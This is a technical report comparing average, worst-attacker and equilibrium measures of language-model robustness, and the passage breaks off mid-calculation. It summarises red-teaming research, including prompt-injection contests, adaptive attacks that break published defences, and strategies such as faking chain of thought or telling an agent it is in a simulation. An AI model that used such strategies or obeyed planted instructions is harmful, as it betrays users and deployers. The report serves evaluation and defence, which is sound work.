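# Defining AI model robustness against populations of attackers: average, worst-case and equilibrium measures

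## What does it mean to be robust against many attackers?

Adversarial robustness is an AI model's ability to keep behaving safely when someone tries to make it behave unsafely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, uses "robustness" more broadly to mean safe behaviour "in a wide range of circumstances", and treats resistance to malicious users as one part of it. Developers and outside testers measure this resistance by red-teaming, in which they search by hand or with software for inputs that make a model misbehave and count how often the search succeeds.

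A model in public use faces many attackers. Some users paste in a prompt they found on a forum, some specialists spend days on a single target, and some programs generate and test thousands of prompts. A model may block a specialist's preferred method and still fail against a forum prompt. To give the model one robustness score, an evaluator has to decide which attackers to include and how much weight to give each.

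This report compares three ways to measure a model's robustness against many attackers. An evaluator can average the model's results over the attackers it is likely to meet, or consider only the attacker that does best against it. The evaluator can also treat attackers and models as the two sides of a game, work out how the attackers would spread their efforts if both sides played well, and average over that spread. These measures can give different answers about which model is most robust, even when the test results are the same.

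### Attackers and success rates

Here, an attacker is a person who tries to make a model behave unsafely, or a program or method for doing so. A jailbreak is a user's prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection is text that an attacker inserts into a model's input, often through a web page or document, so that it works as an instruction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to applications that combine untrusted input with prompts from a more trusted party.

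The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the unsafe behaviour, so a lower rate is better for the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a tester must first choose a set of harmful requests, a judge (a person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success) and a rule for turning many responses into one verdict. The effect of that rule can outweigh everything else. One published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported a success rate of 0.89 for one method, based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and 0.31 for the other, based on a single response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be due more to the way successes were counted than to the methods.

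Ordinary test results show the same effect on a smaller scale. According to developers' own figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection succeed about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rate for the same models and attacks would be roughly 7 percent per try. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) includes the budget in its measure of risk, R(M, π, λ), which is the share of trials in which attack π succeeds against model M within λ steps. For scoring purposes, the same method therefore counts as a different attacker when it has ten thousand tries instead of ten. An "attempt" can be one prompt or a session of several hundred, provided that the tester fixes the budget and reports it.

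### The payoff table

L(m, a) is the attack success rate of attacker a against model m. A payoff table collects these rates, with one row per model and one column per attacker. Researchers already use this layout to compare AI agents across many tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a matrix with agents as rows and tasks as columns.

Unlike tasks, attackers can adapt. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, object that the usual safety test runs a fixed set of jailbreaks against a fixed model once, even though attackers and defenders both adapt. They propose scoring a population of jailbreak strategies against a population of defences and judging each member by its results against all its opponents, so that none can win by specialising against a single rival. Theirs is a position paper with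 no experiments on language models, but every definition below starts from its central table, which scores attacks against defences.

The running example has four models, three attackers and invented numbers:

| Model | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 | Attacker A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| M2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| M4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

M1, M2 and M3 each resist two attackers well and fail badly against the remaining one. M4 is equally vulnerable to all three, failing half the time. These rates are high to keep the arithmetic easy. Well-defended models can do far better. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the most successful family of attacks succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts.

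### Some game theory, by way of rock-paper-scissors

The equilibrium definition uses a few terms from game theory, which rock-paper-scissors can illustrate. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. Always showing rock is a pure strategy, meaning one fixed choice. Rolling a die to decide what to show is a mixed strategy, meaning a probability distribution over pure strategies.

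A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice, or mixture of choices, by the other side. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock. It is also the best response to an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, because it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No pair of pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors is an equilibrium, because after any round at least one player would have done better with another choice. But if both players show each option a third of the time, every choice earns 0 on average, so neither player can gain by switching. The average result at equilibrium is the value of the game, which is 0 here. A two-player zero-sum game with finitely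 many strategies has exactly one value, even if it has several equilibria.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their strategies at random. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) describe equilibrium as game theory's default solution concept. They also prove that no process of adjustment that meets a short list of basic requirements will lead players to an equilibrium in every game. At an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, but real opponents will not necessarily reach one.

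The payoff table becomes a game when a second player, the defender, chooses which model to deploy. The attackers want a high success rate and the defender wants a low one. If the attackers' payoff is L(m, a) and the defender's is −L(m, a), the game is zero-sum. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys methods for building such games from simulated payoffs instead of written rules. It stresses that the resulting game is a model of the real contest, usually covering only some of the players' possible strategies and with sampling error in its payoffs.

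Suppose the defender deploys M1. The attackers' best response is A1, which succeeds 90 percent of the time. The defender's best response to A1 is M3, against which A1 succeeds 10 percent of the time. The attackers then switch to A3, the defender to M2, the attackers to A2, and the defender back to M1. These pure-strategy best responses form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Neither side has a reason to keep switching if both choose at random. If the defender picks M1, M2 or M3 with equal probability, each attacker succeeds at an average rate of (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4, so the attackers gain nothing by preferring one method to another. If the attackers use A1, A2 and A3 equally often, their average success rate is 0.4 against any of the first three models and 0.5 against M4, so the defender cannot get below 0.4. These two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium in which the defender never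 uses M4, and the value of the game is 0.4.

### Three definitions of the score

Let μ(a) be the share of attempts that the evaluator expects from attacker a, so that the shares add up to 1, and let q*(a) be the share of attacker a in the attackers' equilibrium mixture. The three scores of a model m are then:

Average score = Σₐ μ(a) L(m, a)

Worst-attacker score = maxₐ L(m, a)

Equilibrium score = Σₐ q*(a) L(m, a)

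In the running example, with μ giving each attacker a third, they come out as follows:

| Model | Average score | Worst-attacker score | Equilibrium score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| M2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| M3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| M4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

M4 is the best of the four models when judged by its worst attacker, at 0.5 against 0.9, but the worst by the plain average, at 0.5 against 0.4. Both columns use the same models and tests, so an evaluator who publishes only one of them determines whether M4 ranks first or last by choosing the formula.

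The average and equilibrium scores agree here only because the table's symmetry makes q* equal thirds, the same as μ. An evaluator gets μ from logs, surveys or guesswork, while q* is calculated from the numbers in the table. If half of all attempts instead came from A1 and a quarter from each of the other attackers, M1's average score would rise to 0.525, putting it behind M4, and M3's would fall to 0.325. The equilibrium scores would not change, because the success rates would be the same.

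People who evaluate game-playing programs have argued over this choice for some years. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced the equilibrium score to that field as Nash averaging. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) argue for it on the grounds that a uniform average weights all opponents equally, although some matter much more than others. An equilibrium mixture concentrates on rational opponents, and obviously flawed ones should count for less because a player is less likely to meet them. Li and Wellman use a slightly different quantity, regret, which is the gap between a strategy's result and the best available result against the same mixture. In the running table, regret is 0 for M1, M2 and M3 and 0.1 for M4, so the order of the models is the same.

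Li and Wellman qualify the argument by saying that if an evaluator has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws, the measure should reflect those flaws. This matters a good deal for AI safety because many people who attack language models reuse old prompts and never test whether a better one exists. Evaluators need evidence about how such attackers behave, in addition to the formula, to determine whether rational play describes them well.

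### Ranking, guaranteeing and forecasting

People also want different things from a robustness score, and a score that serves one purpose can be useless for another. A buyer wants to rank several models to find the safest choice. A regulator may want a guarantee that no attacker succeeds more often than some limit. An insurer or a developer's risk team may want a forecast of next year's harm.

A ranking depends only on the order of the models' scores, so the main requirement is that the scores be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize current practice mostly on this point. In one of their worked examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system, the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.6. This false gap is larger than the gap between M4 and its rivals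 on the plain average. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that the choice of attackers can also reorder models, when they compared single prompts with longer conversations.

A guarantee is a claim about every attacker in some class, so an average cannot support it. M1's average of 0.4 is compatible with a success rate of 0.9 for one attacker. The equilibrium score cannot support a guarantee either, at least for a single model. M1 scores 0.4 against the equilibrium mixture, but an attacker who knows that M1 is in use can ignore the mixture and play A1. The worst-attacker score does apply to every attacker in a class, but that class includes only the attackers in the table. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states the same restriction explicitly, treating the measured success rate as an estimate of vulnerability relative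 to a fixed family of attacks.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rank leading models on a sample of widely accessible jailbreaks. The leaderboard, from the research group FAR.AI, also sets a minimum standard. A model that fails it has safeguards below the state of the art, but passing does not guarantee that a model is secure, because the sample leaves out some methods. As Timm, Struppek and colleagues write, "attackers are varied and search for the weakest link in security".

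Forecasting harm takes the most information, because the evaluator needs to know the actual mix of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each success does. Leaving damage aside, 1,000 attempts spread evenly over A1, A2 and A3 would succeed about 400 times against M1 and about 500 times against M4. A developer who wants fewer incidents should therefore prefer M1, while a regulator who wants a ceiling on every attacker's success rate should prefer M4. The forecast for M1 holds only as long as the mix stays the same. If attackers learn that A1 works and all 1,000 attempts switch to it, about 900 would succeed against M1 and still about 500 against M4.

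## When is an average over expected attackers the right measure?

In statistical decision theory, the average score is called the Bayes risk, written R(m) for model m. The attack success rate is the loss, and the evaluator's expected mix of attackers, μ, is the prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the outcome. The Bayes choice is the model with the lowest R(m). If a developer chose at random among several models, the risk would be a weighted average of their risks, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. An evaluator who goes by the average therefore has no reason to recommend such a mixture.

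Suppose the evaluator expects 70 percent of attempts to come from A1, 20 percent from A2 and 10 percent from A3. M3's score is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.67 for M1, 0.33 for M2 and 0.50 for M4, so the evaluator picks M3, which has the lowest score. About 200 of every 1,000 attempts against M3 should succeed.

An average over expected attackers is useful when harms add up and attackers do not react. For example, twice as many stolen accounts do about twice as much harm. The expected total harm is then the number of attempts times R(m) times the harm from one success. This holds even if the attempts are correlated, as when many attackers copy the same prompt, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

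The second condition is harder to meet. M3 has a low score because few attackers use A3. If all the attackers switched to A3, the number of successes would rise from 200 to 900.

### Where the prior comes from

Some developers estimate how many people will attempt serious harm and how hard they will try. They do this as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends such arguments for showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. A worked example comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The attackers differ in how much time they will invest,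 so the prior is a distribution over effort, f(t), in place of a distribution over methods. Expected yearly harm is

N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per success and p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. This is a Bayes risk multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage.

Experts estimate N, D and f(t), while red-teaming is used to estimate how the safeguards change p(t). Each red-teamer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes to get past the safeguards, adding time for every account ban. This extra time shifts the p(t) curve. If a project takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and evading the safeguards takes another 20, an attacker who spends 50 days has the same chance of success as one who spends 30 days without safeguards. Some attackers will give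 up before then, and the developer can use f(t) to estimate how many.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of independent attempts each year, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. However, a developer can choose cautious parameter values. Clymer and colleagues also recommend hiring red-teamers more skilled than the expected novices, so that the measured delay is shorter than the one a real novice would face.

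*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage. The starting values came from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these factors, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than on probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

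Public contests provide data on actual attack attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Participants planted instructions in the emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read during a task. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers concealed, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

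These rates are averages over the people who took part and the attacks they chose to try. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the contest's μ mostly reflects the habits of 50 people. Participants could also switch freely between models, so each model faced a somewhat different mix of attackers. Dziemian and colleagues still think the differences in robustness are real, because most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers and the models with more attackers did not clearly fare worse.

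A second test in the same study used a different mix of attacks. The researchers took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, as only 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeded against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the least robust model in the contest by a wide margin, but its rate in this test was 45 percent, lower than Nova 1 Premier's 51 percent and Qwen3 VL 235B's 53 percent.

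Neither mix is typical of ordinary use. Contest participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on vulnerability to one-shot attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

Scans of the web give some idea of the attacks that agents meet outside contests. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns. SecurityWeek reported that Google's Gemini model and human reviewers then removed false positives, which left pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Google's researchers, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, mostly found individual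 site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking and did not use the advanced methods in recent research. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

An evaluator who took μ from the contest would therefore expect much more skilled attackers than one who took it from the scan. The scan also has gaps, because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, a search for known patterns misses new ones, and a count of pages does not measure how often agents read them. A developer's own logs would be a better guide to the attacks on a particular product, although they too include only the attacks that someone recognised.

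### Attackers who choose, but not perfectly

So far the prior has fixed what each attacker does. Researchers who study physical security use the prior to fix only which types of attacker exist and how likely each is, and let each type choose its own attack. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) models a guard who sets a randomised patrol and a robber who observes it before choosing a target. The guard does not know which type of robber will come, but assigns each type a probability. Each type picks the target that is best for itself, and the guard chooses the patrol with the highest expected reward over all types. This model is called a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Finding the best patrol is computationally hard in general, but the paper's algorithm was fast enough to form the core of a system that Los Angeles International Airport was then testing.

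In the running example, suppose that most attackers keep to the 70-20-10 mix above, while a share s can use any of the three methods and always pick the one that works best against the deployed model. M3's score becomes 0.2(1 − s) + 0.9s, a weighted blend of its average and worst-attacker scores. If a tenth of the attackers are this flexible, M3 scores 0.27 and is still the best choice. M4 overtakes it only when s passes 3/7, or about 43 percent. An evaluator who worries that attackers may react to the deployed model can include that possibility in the prior and see how much it affects the choice of model.

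Attackers may also attack at different rates. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) draws each attacker's type and intensity from a joint distribution, so the two can be correlated. This model would suit the prompt injection contest, where a few people made most of the attempts.

Real people do not always pick the best attack, even when they have all the information they need. Quantal response is a model of such behaviour, in which better options are more likely but mistakes happen, and costly mistakes happen less often than cheap ones. If U(a) is the attacker's expected gain from option a, the probability of choosing it is

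q(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ_b exp(λU(b))

The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. If attackers facing M3 choose among A1, A2 and A3 in this way, with the success rate as their payoff, M3's score is 0.4 at λ = 0, about 0.67 at λ = 2 and close to 0.9 for very large λ. M4 scores 0.5 at every λ. The evaluator has to estimate λ instead of guessing a share for every attacker.

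Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested this on people in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), which extends a 2011 conference paper. They designed an online game modelled on the Los Angeles airport, with eight gates and three guards. Players saw the probability that each gate was guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. They then chose one gate, and earned a cent for each point. The experimenters compared ten defensive strategies on seven sets of rewards and penalties, with at least 80 players for each combination.

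In all seven sets, defences based on quantal response gave the defender a statistically significantly better average result than maximin, which prepares for the attack that would hurt the defender most. In six of the seven, they also significantly beat a defence that assumed perfectly rational attackers. However, maximin generally gave the best result against the single most damaging player. Which defence was better therefore depended on whether the measure was average or worst-case, much as it does with M3 and M4.

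In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues later proposed a method that limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best option. It needs no model of human choice, and it beat quantal response in a comparison over more than 100 sets of payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) then improved the quantal response model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. In their version, attackers weigh the chance of getting caught, the reward and the penalty separately, rather than calculating a correct expected value. The new model's predictions fitted players' choices in 51 percent of the test cases, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response. Defenders using the new model did significantly better than those using the robust method in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and significantly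 worse in one.

Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They were more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. Against them, the improved model beat the robust method in six cases and lost in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. Planning for expected attackers therefore helped when those attackers were described well, and helped less as the attackers became more expert.

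People who attack language models may make smaller mistakes than the players studied by Yang and colleagues, who got no feedback until the end, because someone attacking a chatbot can see the reply and try again. Even so, the prompt injection contest suggests that poor choices are common. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts by strategy and found that faking the model's own chain of thought worked best, succeeding in 4.3 percent of about 14,000 attempts. Redefining words so that a harmful action sounded harmless worked only 1.9 percent of the time, yet participants used it in about 34,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because strategies overlapped and participants used them on different models and tasks, but it suggests that many participants were not choosing their best response.

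### If the prior is wrong

The average relies on μ, which is a guess, and how much this matters depends on what the score is for. If all the models would attract equally many attackers, an error in the total number of attempts, on which Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed so much, multiplies every model's expected harm by the same factor. The forecast is then wrong, but the ranking doesn't change. Errors in the shares can change the ranking, but an evaluator can check how large they would have to be. With A2 held at 20 percent, A3's share could rise from 10 to about 24 percent, and A1's fall by the same amount, before M2 overtook M3. Informed people who disagree about whether A3 accounts for 5 or 15 percent of attempts can therefore still agree on M3. If their estimates range from 10 to 40 percent, the average can't settle which of the two models is better, and the evaluator should say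 so. The mix of attacks in a test suite matters too, because near-copies of one attack increase its weight even if nobody intended them to.

A more serious difficulty is that publishing a defence can change the prior. Attackers learn which attacks a new model blocks and stop using them, and anyone who finds one that works may post it for others to use. Training can cause a similar problem. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on a limited set of attacks can quickly overfit to its patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The average over the old attacks then falls much further than the real risk.

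Frequent updating is a partial solution. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and new rounds can capture new methods. Clymer and colleagues propose that red-teamers keep working after release, with access to the same forums and black markets as real attackers. They also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks every harmful request, suddenly appeared. With their example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit because each attempt takes a novice a long time, so a developer who could respond within one month would be in time.

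That margin depends on attacks being slow. Clymer and colleagues concede that a developer probably could not react in time to a harm that takes only days, and they leave the problem open. Attackers are also getting faster at finding new methods. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack its models automatically, and in OpenAI's tests on scenarios from the 2025 contest, it found more working attacks than the human participants had. A prior estimated from those participants was therefore out of date within a year for any developer whose attackers might have a similar tool.

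Then there is the rare attacker who does most of the damage. Counting successes treats a prank and a stolen medical database alike, but Bayes risk does not require this. The evaluator can multiply each success rate by the damage d(a) that a success by attacker a would do:

R(m) = Σₐ μ(a) d(a) L(m, a)

If a successful attack by A3 does ten times as much damage as one by A1 or A2, the scores become 0.85 for M1, 0.42 for M2, 1.01 for M3 and 0.95 for M4. M3 drops from first place to last, even though A3 still makes only a tenth of the attempts.

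The formula can account for rare attackers, but the data may not be enough to estimate how common they are. If an evaluator finds none of a certain kind in 3,000 logged attempts, the true share of that kind could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If such an attacker does a thousand times the usual damage, that 0.1 percent would carry about as much weight as all the other attackers together. The evaluator cannot tell from the logs whether to include that weight, so the score depends mainly on expert judgement.

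### When one success is a catastrophe

Some harms do not add up at all. If a single success would let someone release a dangerous pathogen, a developer cares mainly about whether there is any success, and much less about how many there are. For N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the expected number of successes is Np, while the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The two are nearly equal when Np is small and come apart as it grows. The lowest and highest success rates from the prompt injection contest illustrate the difference:

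| Attempts | Expected successes at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Expected successes at 8.5% | Chance of at least one at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.85 | 58.9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39.4% | 8.5 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 85 | over 99.99% |

For harms that add up, the model with an average success rate (p) of 0.5 percent is 17 times better in every row than the one with 8.5 percent. For a catastrophe, it is much better at 10 attempts but hardly better at 1,000. The order of the two models never changes, because a lower p always means a lower chance of at least one success. But to keep that chance below 1 percent over 10,000 attempts, p would have to be about one in a million.

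The calculation also relies on the attempts being independent, which Clymer and colleagues assume but shared jailbreaks make doubtful. Take 1,000 attempts with an average success rate of 0.1 percent. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 63 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1 percent chance that a universal jailbreak exists, and that everyone uses it if it does. The probability of at least one success is then 0.1 percent, but if the jailbreak exists, all 1,000 attempts succeed. The average score is the same in both cases, with one expected success. The contest fell somewhere between these extremes. Dziemian and colleagues found that 63 nearly identical successful attacks, covering 21 scenarios and nine models, used one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation.

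A very low average can also hide a dangerous attacker. A model might block every attacker except one kind, which makes one of every 10,000 attempts and succeeds 90 percent of the time. The average attack success rate would be 0.009 percent, far below anything in the contest, but the chance of at least one success over 10,000 attempts would still be about 59 percent. Most test suites would be too small to include this kind of attacker.

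## What does the worst single attacker reveal, and what does it hide?

An evaluator who has no reliable estimate of the attacker mix can still choose a model with the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The rule picks the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. If the loss is the attack success rate, a model's worst loss is its worst-attacker score, so the rule picks M4 in the running example. An attacker's share of attempts doesn't affect this score, so an attacker that makes only one in 10,000 attempts can determine it.

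Game theorists use a closely related measure called exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) define it as a strategy's loss, relative to equilibrium play, against the opponent that does best against it. For a single deployed model, this is the worst-attacker score minus the value of the game. The value in the running example is 0.4, so M1, M2 and M3 have an exploitability of 0.5 and M4 has 0.1. Subtracting the same value from every score doesn't change the order of the models, so an evaluator who only wants a ranking doesn't need to compute the equilibrium.

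Attackers who spread their efforts over several methods can't do better against a fixed model than the best of those methods. If attacker a makes a share q(a) of the attempts, the overall success rate is a weighted average of the individual rates, and an average is never higher than its highest member:

Σₐ q(a) L(m, a) ≤ maxₐ L(m, a)

The expected success rate is linear in each attacker's share of the attempts, so a single attacker always attains the maximum. An even mix of A1 and A3, for example, succeeds against M1 at a rate of 0.55, and moving any attempts from A3 to A1 raises that rate. The worst-attacker score is therefore the highest average score that any prior over attackers could give the model, and the evaluator only has to check three columns instead of infinitely many mixtures. The defender, however, can benefit from mixing, since a random choice among M1, M2 and M3 limits every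 attacker to a success rate of 0.4, provided the attackers don't know which model they face.

### Training an attacker to find the worst case

The maximum is easy to read off a table, but the table may not include the best attacker. One remedy is to train an attacker against the model. Once the model is fixed, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, which responds to each move according to set probabilities. Only one player is left, so the attacker can learn through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a reward. The best possible policy in that environment is by definition a best response to the model.

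Timbers and colleagues built such a learner for two-player games. It simulates possible continuations of a game, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the outcome, and the opponent's own policy to predict replies. In card games, it also uses that policy to infer which cards the opponent is likely to hold.

They first tested the learner on games small enough to calculate the exact answer. In Leduc poker, a six-card version of poker, it won 98 percent of what a perfect best response would win from a random player, and 99 or 100 percent against players with simple habits such as always raising. In small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the chase game Scotland Yard, it played opponents partly trained towards an equilibrium and found between 95 and 99.9 percent of their true exploitability.

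Exact answers are out of reach in larger games, so a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. If the attacker wins 40 percent of the time, the model is at least that vulnerable, but a better attacker might win more. Timbers and colleagues saw how loose the bound can be when they attacked two Go programs trained with DeepMind's AlphaZero method. The first program won only 23 percent of its games against the second, yet the attacker beat the first in about 20 percent of games and the second in about 40 percent, so the weaker program looked harder to exploit. They then trained the attacker against an opponent that barely looked ahead at first and was gradually strengthened, and the attacker's win rate rose to around 90 percent. Since 20 and 40 percent were both lower bounds, their order did not establish which program was more exploitable.

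Similarly, in poker, an older search method won at most 0.763 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per hand from a strong program called Slumbot. When researchers restricted the same method to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, it won about 4 big blinds per hand. A restriction cannot increase a perfect best response's winnings, so the unrestricted search must have missed most of Slumbot's weakness.

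Sampling error has the opposite effect and inflates the highest observed success rate. Suppose ten attackers all have a true success rate of 10 percent and the tester gives each 100 attempts. The highest observed rate will be about 15 percent on average, because it comes from whichever attacker was luckiest. The tester can correct this by running that attacker again on fresh attempts, but this won't account for attackers that nobody has built.

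### Adaptive attackers against language models

For years most developers of defences for language models tested them only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general search programs that took no account of the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with attackers that adapted to each one. Some attackers were programs that revised their attempts in response to feedback, and others were people in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but against adaptive attackers the rate was above 90 percent for most of them.

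The table gives some of their prompt injection results. The fixed attack is a standard template, while the search program could query the defended model up to 800 times in each scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
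| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Model Armor and PIGuard are filters, and MELON runs the model again without the user's request to check whether it takes the same actions. On GPT-5 Mini the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so its results could not show whether any defence helped. The search program's results differed by up to 28 percentage points between defences. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent without a defence.

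Attackers also do better when they know how the defence works. In a test of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded 76 percent of the time without this knowledge and 95 percent with a full description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude from these results that even a good evaluation that fails to break a defence can never prove that the defence is robust.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the advantage an adaptive attacker gains by learning from the advantage it gains by having more tries. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another into breaking a rule of its task, such as keeping a password secret. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers what it tried and how the defender replied, while the defender starts afresh each round. Three models played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.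 In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the contests against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and in 1 percent of those against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the success rates were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended.

In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, an attacker with access to its history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without the history, it succeeded in none of 36, although it had the same 15 tries. At least in those scenarios, extra tries didn't help an attacker that couldn't learn from them. In another test, a defender that remembered earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57 to 31 percent.

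The rates of 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent are averages over three attackers, not worst-attacker scores. Jain and colleagues also give the number of distinct successful inputs for the best single attacker, which puts the worst-attacker scores at about 14 percent for Opus, 15 percent for GPT-5.4 and 23 percent for Gemini. Together the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one did alone, but they used three times as many contests. By the linearity argument, the best attacker should have had more successes than the group if it had played all the contests itself. But it might have kept finding the same few weaknesses. Some of its lead may also be luck, because it was identified as the best from these same results.

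### The worst attack on each input

Even a worst-attacker score averages over the inputs or tasks on which the attacker is tested. Jain and colleagues found that their overall rates hid very different weaknesses. With Opus as the attacker and 60 contests per defender, attempts to extract a secret from the session succeeded 38 times against Opus, 14 times against GPT-5.4 and 12 times against Gemini. On a task where the attacker could fake an authoritative update, it succeeded 0 times against Opus, once against GPT-5.4 and 47 times against Gemini.

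An attacker who can see whether an attempt worked doesn't have to commit to one method. It can try A1 on a harmful request, then A2 if that fails, then A3. If the three methods succeed independently of one another, this breaks M1 on

1 − (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 92.8 percent

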